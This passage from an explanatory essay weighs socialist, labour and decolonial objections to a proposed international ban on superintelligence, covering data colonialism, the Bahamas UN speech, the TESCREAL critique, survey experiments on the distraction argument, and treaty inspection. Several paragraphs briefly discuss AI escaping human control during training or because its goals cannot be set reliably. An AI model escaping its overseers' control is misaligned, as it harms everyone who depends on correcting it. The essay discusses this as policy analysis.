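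Public ownership of the AI company alone would achieve little. Suppose the public held half the shares in the model's supplier, as Sanders proposes, and the insurer used the model without restriction. Even if the supplier's whole $500,000 fee were profit, the public's half would be about $4,200 for each of the 60 dismissed clerks, who had each cost the insurer $50,000. Most of the saving would go to the insurer's shareholders or customers. If the supplier had no competitors, it could charge up to $3 million, the full cost of the clerks it replaced, and the public's half could reach $25,000 per clerk. The incumbents' advantage would then partly benefit the public, at the expense of everyone who buys insurance.

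A union veto produces Fain's 32-hour week without nationalisation. But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and customers could move to a non-union insurer.

Scher and colleagues say that a halt would be an effective tool against mass unemployment caused by AI, and that people who do not fear an AI takeover might support it for that reason. A halt would work this way for models that nobody has trained yet, but MIRI's draft would let the insurer use the office model if it already existed when the treaty took effect, and the 60 clerks could still lose their jobs. Sanders and Casar's bill might protect them better, since a model that matched people at most office tasks could fall under its definition of superintelligence.

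### If nobody can control the machine

*The silent bomb* accepts that AI might escape human control, but says the core of the problem lies in ownership and competition, "not in any lack of knowledge of the risks". Competition is certainly part of the problem, since a publicly owned laboratory could stop work without going bankrupt, and a government that owned all its country's laboratories could end the race among them. However, Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI a particular goal, and changing the owner would not supply that knowledge. The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986 belonged to a socialist state, and its operators had not been properly warned of a dangerous flaw in the control rods that its designers had known about.

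Public ownership in one country would also not end the rivalry between countries. Blake wants the international working class to own AI in common, which might end that rivalry, but he offers no reason to expect this to happen before someone builds a superintelligence. A ban would give his movement more time, and a later socialist government could still automate work once it knew how to do so safely.

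If loss of control is likely, the objection about free time is the weakest, because an uncontrollable machine would not free anyone from work. In that case, the objections about existing owners and great-power enforcement still hold, but as reasons to demand better terms, such as public access to the frozen models and a council that the strongest states do not run. All three objections remain strong for someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein as saying that superintelligence is not coming and that the risk is "the technofascists" who control the software.

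A system could escape control while a laboratory was still training or testing it, before clerks had any chance to keep it out of their office. Refusal at that stage would have to come from the laboratory's own researchers. More than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies have asked for tools to slow development. A strike by enough of the leading technical staff could halt frontier training in the United States without a treaty, but it would be unlikely to last long unless researchers in China stopped as well.

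## Decolonial objections

Decolonial thinkers hold that colonial relations of power and knowledge persist after formal independence, and that people should undo them. Someone with this view may reject both the AI industry and a prohibition treaty, because the same few countries would dominate both. If researchers at the leading laboratories went on strike, decolonial thinkers would still object, whatever the researchers wanted, that a few thousand people, many of them in California, were deciding the future of AI for everyone else.

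The decolonial objection differs from the argument that poor countries have a right to economic growth. A minister considering a foreign company's plan for a data centre may mainly want to know how many jobs it would bring, while a decolonial critic would ask who owned it, whose data it processed and whether people living nearby could have refused it. Benefit sharing might persuade the minister to accept a ban, but the critic could still object that rich countries had set the terms and then paid for poorer countries' consent.

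### Coloniality and data colonialism

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) applies the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's idea of coloniality, meaning patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. The paper distinguishes ending foreign rule over a territory from structural decolonisation, which challenges the economic arrangements, languages and standards of knowledge that colonial rule left behind.

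Mohamed and colleagues cite as one example Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. Another example is data labelling, the work of marking up text and images so that AI systems can learn from them. Companies often send this work to former colonies and pay very little for it, though Mohamed and colleagues concede that it also brings income and flexible hours.

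Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias gave the criticism its best-known name, "data colonialism", in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that companies now take records of people's lives as earlier colonisers took land, treating them as a raw material free to take. In their account, Americans and Europeans supply data as well as people in poor countries, and both the United States and China are centres of this power. The comparison has limits, because people whose photographs help train a model still have the photographs, while families who lost their land could no longer farm it. Data collection has also not involved killing on the scale of colonial conquest. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing the economic role of the two kinds of taking, not their violence.

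In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares companies such as OpenAI to empires that claim other people's resources, exploit labour and justify themselves with a civilising mission. Rachel Adams, who heads a research centre on AI governance in South Africa, argues in *The New Empire of AI* that the technology is deepening inequality between countries along old colonial lines. Neither calls for abolishing all AI. Adams helped to draft the African Union's AI strategy, which encourages the use of AI. Hao admires Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built speech recognition for its own language from recordings that its community agreed to share. Such a system needs so little computing power that even MIRI's draft treaty would almost certainly permit it.

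Decolonial thought does not imply a single position on a ban. Mohamed and colleagues describe one strand that refuses to imitate the West, and its supporters might welcome an end to the race to superintelligence. Another strand keeps existing knowledge but adds what has been left out, and its supporters would probably want to rewrite the treaty with more people involved.

### The Bahamas speech and the July statement

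Philip Davis, the prime minister of the Bahamas, told the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026, "This is colonisation by data." He said, "It does not arrive with ships and flags." IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026) reports his argument that data is the newest raw material in the world economy, and that digital platforms can take information from developing societies and return versions of their identities shaped elsewhere.

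Most of Davis's (2026) speech, *National Statement by Prime Minister Philip Davis*, was about sovereignty. He recalled the Athenian envoys who told the small island of Melos that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. "A sovereignty that must ask permission is not sovereignty," he said. "It is a lease." He also asked for reparations for slavery, an end to the American embargo on Cuba, more help for Haiti and a stronger voice for small countries, according to *PM* (2026), a report in the Nassau newspaper The Tribune.

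None of these published passages mentions banning or slowing AI. Davis's other speeches suggest that he wants to take part in the digital economy on better terms. In an earlier speech, he urged Caribbean countries to invest in their own data storage and regulate foreign digital companies (The Tribune, *PM warns on threat of ‘digital colonisation’*). At a telecommunications forum in Nassau, he asked small island states to stop being "rule-takers" and help write the rules (Bahamas Office of the Prime Minister, *Bahamas Prime Minister Calls on Small Island States to Reject “Sovereignty Discount”*, 2026).

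Other people use the language of colonialism for ordinary trade disputes. *The new era of data colonialism*, an article in the Botswanan newspaper Mmegi, applies it to a World Trade Organization agreement that kept digital transmissions free of customs duties for 28 years. The agreement lapsed on 31 March 2026 after India, South Africa and others opposed its renewal because it cost them revenue. These governments wanted to tax digital trade, which means they expected it to continue.

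The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, two networks of campaign groups, issued a more radical joint statement on 3 July 2026. They say that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while people in the Global South provide minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid labour. They conclude that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy", and demand corporate accountability, fairer rules on data and an end to "AI extractivism".

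The published summary of the statement does not mention a ban either. The groups' demand for publicly owned computing power could conflict with a ban, because MIRI's draft would not let a public cluster train a model above the ceiling. The cluster could still run existing models for hospitals and schools, which might be most of what the groups want. They would probably object more strongly to the Council, because its two members, the United States and China, are home to the corporations they complain about.

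### Who is "humanity"?

People who warn of extinction from AI usually describe a threat to humanity as a whole. The Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter argued in 2003 that Western thought has long treated the prosperous European man as if he were the human being in general. A decolonial critic can extend her argument to AI, since people in a few rich countries issue most of the warnings and describe a catastrophe that would reach them. On this view, "humanity" in their warnings mainly means people like themselves, and a treaty based on those warnings would protect their interests first.

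A review of AI ethics guidelines cited by Mohamed and colleagues found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia under-represented. Mohamed and colleagues also criticise the 2017 Asilomar principles, which dealt with autonomous weapons and the safety of very general AI, for overlooking that conflict zones in developing countries feel such dangers first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihood is at stake when people in wealthy countries fear for human existence, though it adds that nobody should dismiss the risk entirely.

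Some peoples have already experienced a catastrophe on this scale. By one estimate, the Indigenous population of the Americas fell by about 90% between 1492 and 1600. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte has criticised climate campaigners for describing a dreadful future that closely resembles what Indigenous peoples have been living through since colonisation. A similar objection to an AI treaty would be that governments make treaties to prevent such catastrophes only when the rich are threatened.

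*The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, groups together seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. The movements share many members and donors, and tend to hope that technology will transform human beings or fill space with their descendants. Gebru and Torres trace these hopes to twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to "improve" the human stock by controlling who had children. They argue that the same attitudes now drive the race to build human-level AI, and that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps the companies building it avoid accountability.

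The critique has some force against MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is a central figure in the Rationalist movement. MIRI began in 2000 as an institute for building superintelligence and later turned against that goal. Longtermism can also have the consequences that decolonial critics fear, and someone who accepts those consequences should not be writing treaty terms for Malawi. In a 2013 dissertation, for example, the philosopher Nick Beckstead reasoned that saving a life in a rich country is, other things being equal, substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer people do more to shape the far future.

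The history of an idea does not determine whether it is true. If engineers cannot control a superintelligence, it will be dangerous regardless of what its critics believe about space travel. Some members of the seven movements want to build superintelligence as fast as possible, while others want to forbid it. The case for a ban does not depend on longtermism either, since Bostrom's model can justify a ban of about a decade for the sake of living people alone. Many of the ban's supporters, such as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, have no obvious connection to any of the movements.

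Gebru and Torres reach a conclusion close to the position of the campaigners for a ban. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of trying to build one that does everything. Their reason is partly safety, because nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system with no defined purpose. A treaty that allowed narrow systems and banned general ones would put much of their advice into law, although they would presumably want different people to draft it.

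The best reply to the argument about "humanity" starts from the decolonial critics' own principles. If a superintelligence killed everyone, more than four-fifths of the dead would be people in developing countries, who have had almost no say in building it and would have received little of the profit. Mohamed and colleagues object to companies that test software on people abroad without protection or consent, and building a machine that might kill everyone is a larger experiment of the same kind. Anyone who thinks the danger is real therefore has a decolonial reason to stop the experiment, though those who think it imaginary can fairly ask why this danger gets diplomats' attention when malaria has killed hundreds of thousands of people every year.

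### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a 2021 paper by Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had called language models "stochastic parrots" because they recombine text without understanding it. Nine days later, the four researchers published a statement against the letter. They said AI's harms came from the acts of people and companies, and listed worker exploitation, large-scale data theft, synthetic media that reproduce prejudice, and the concentration of power. They asked for laws requiring companies to label synthetic media and document their training data. They would have had more reason to object to a campaign for a treaty that might last decades than to a call for a six-month pause.

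Low pay for data work was a problem at the time. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect it. OpenAI was paying their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour.

According to the distraction argument, warnings about extinction use up limited public concern, money and political time, leaving less for people whom AI harms today. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, as saying that "AI is already killing us today", through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power. The paper argues that after 60 years neither recursive self-improvement nor strategic misalignment has appeared, so governments should deal with the harms they can observe. The claim that neither has appeared is weaker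 now. AI systems write much of the code at the companies that build them, and The Straits Times reports that the UN debate of September 2026 followed several safety breaches.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern directly. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, some people saw five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, other groups saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

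The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with no headlines. A dash means the main results do not report that measure for the study.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
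| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If existential warnings distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should all be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 preregistered hypotheses, so three or four would seem to succeed by luck even if all were false. After they corrected for this, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The largest study, meant partly to check that result, found a small rise instead. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely, though a small one remains possible. Its participants also rated AI as more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely.

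This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make Americans care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of repetition, and no evidence about attitudes in Kenya or Brazil. The decolonial worry is also partly about which present harms people in rich countries notice. Among immediate harms, participants worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, and they could worry about all of these without thinking about a data labeller in Nairobi.

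Hoes and Gilardi also did not measure what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The evidence on governments is mixed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring, regulates AI in hiring and policing, and also imposes duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 amid alarm about frontier models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That fits the distraction argument, except that ministers spoke mainly of crime and national security rather than extinction.

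*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the argument that warnings of extinction distract from immediate concerns, including the claim that such warnings lead politicians to legislate for the future. It finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside the warnings. However, attention to both can grow while the subject is new and funders are generous, and a treaty would put more strain on both. Small countries have few diplomats, so if negotiations on chips and inspectors took several years, the Bahamas might have nobody to send to talks on data workers' pay.

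Other writers reject the choice between present and future harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), whose author was academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does today can make other global dangers worse. Disinformation that weakens trust in governments, for instance, would make it harder for them to agree on a treaty and enforce it. Negotiators who took this seriously could include labour standards for data work in the treaty, though every added subject would give some government another reason not to sign.

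### Inspection and force

An AI ban would have a precedent in the Brussels Act of 1890, which restricted some people's access to a dangerous technology for humanitarian reasons. In it, the European powers and several other states agreed to suppress the African slave trade. Because slave raiders used guns, the treaty prohibited the import of modern rifles into most of Africa between 20° north and 22° south, with exceptions for the forces of the colonial authorities. The danger was real, but the treaty also helped Europeans conquer people who could not obtain equal weapons. Ethiopia, which did obtain modern rifles, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and kept its independence.

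A decolonial critic can say that an AI ban would work as the Brussels Act did. Powerful states would name a danger, send officials to inspect weaker states, and keep the right to attack any that refused. Unlike the Brussels Act, MIRI's draft would bind the powerful states too, though their armies could keep existing models. This objection resembles India's complaint of "nuclear apartheid", but it concerns a history of invasion more than legal status.

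Inspectors have abused their access before. In the 1990s the United Nations sent a commission to Iraq to find and destroy forbidden weapons, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the commission's work to spy on the Iraqi government. In September 2026, days before Davis spoke at the General Assembly, his government complained that undercover American drug agents had operated in the Bahamas without permission, The Tribune reports. The American ambassador called the allegation "fake news", and the Bahamian attorney general replied that the United States would not accept Bahamian officers doing the same there. Davis did not mention the dispute in his speech, but a government with that experience would read a treaty's inspection clauses carefully.

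In *Prime Minister Davis's Remarks at the Opening Ceremony*, a speech about telecommunications at the Nassau forum, Davis (2026) described a lighthouse that a British imperial agency built on a Bahamian cay because shipping interests elsewhere had petitioned for it. "It was not built at our request," he said. About one ship a month was being wrecked on the reef, and the lighthouse, first lit in 1863, saved lives. But many islanders lived by salvaging wrecks, and by local accounts some of them tried to sabotage its construction. The story illustrates how a safety measure imposed from outside can be worth having and still take away someone's living, and why people who had no part in the decision are more likely to resist it.

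Supporters of a ban can point out that most inspections would take place elsewhere if American and Chinese corporations really control over 90% of AI data-centre capacity. This would reverse colonial practice, in which the great powers inspected others without being inspected themselves. The reply is much less convincing for the use of force, because no coalition is likely to bomb a data centre in Virginia, whereas a small state that defied the Council would have little to deter an attack.

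States in the Global South have also written strict prohibitions. Latin American governments banned nuclear weapons from their region in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco. Since 1991, Brazilian and Argentine inspectors have checked each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency. The first global treaty on hazardous waste mostly regulated the trade, so in 1991 African states adopted the Bamako Convention, which bans hazardous waste imports into Africa. An AI treaty could copy these arrangements by letting regional agencies carry out inspections and by requiring a vote of the region's own members before anyone used force there. Such a treaty would be slower to stop a secret project, so MIRI's drafters would probably resist it.

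### Common ground and support for a pause

A ban would directly serve some decolonial aims. Companies that could not train larger models would need fewer new data centres and, according to the estimates based on chip demand, would buy at least 30% fewer AI chips. In 2020 Google obtained a permit for a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, that could have used 169 litres of water a second. That is about 170 litres a day for each of the district's roughly 85,000 residents, about as much as a person uses at home. Residents campaigned against the project, a Chilean court partly withdrew the permit in 2024, and Google said it would redesign the project. Hao reports the campaign sympathetically. Her book originally overstated the project's water use relative to the residents' by a factor of about a thousand, but she later corrected the error.

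Decolonial critics and supporters of a ban share only some goals. A ban would not stop police forces from using face recognition, return anyone's data or raise anyone's pay. Less AI training would also mean less work for data labellers. When Sama ended its contract with OpenAI early in 2022, some of the Kenyan workers moved to worse-paid projects and others lost their jobs. A decolonial critic who supported a ban would therefore want it to come with labour rights and help for data labellers.

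Some campaigners and public figures outside the rich countries do want to halt or limit advanced AI. In May 2024 the campaign group PauseAI held protests in 13 countries, including Brazil, according to *Time*. Several Chinese experts had already backed the 2023 letter. In September 2025 the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa presented an appeal at the General Assembly for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, signed it. The appeal calls for binding prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, which is part of what a ban would do, but it does not call for a pause.

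These names disprove the claim that only people in rich Western countries worry about extreme risks from AI, but they are weak evidence of popular support. PauseAI began in the Netherlands, and a critic could call the Brazilian protest a branch of a European campaign. Prominent African supporters of a pause are harder to find, although decolonial writers discuss Africa more than any other continent. Those writers also have difficulty claiming to speak for Africa. Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked for Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, list "speaking for the oppressed" among the pitfalls of their own theory.
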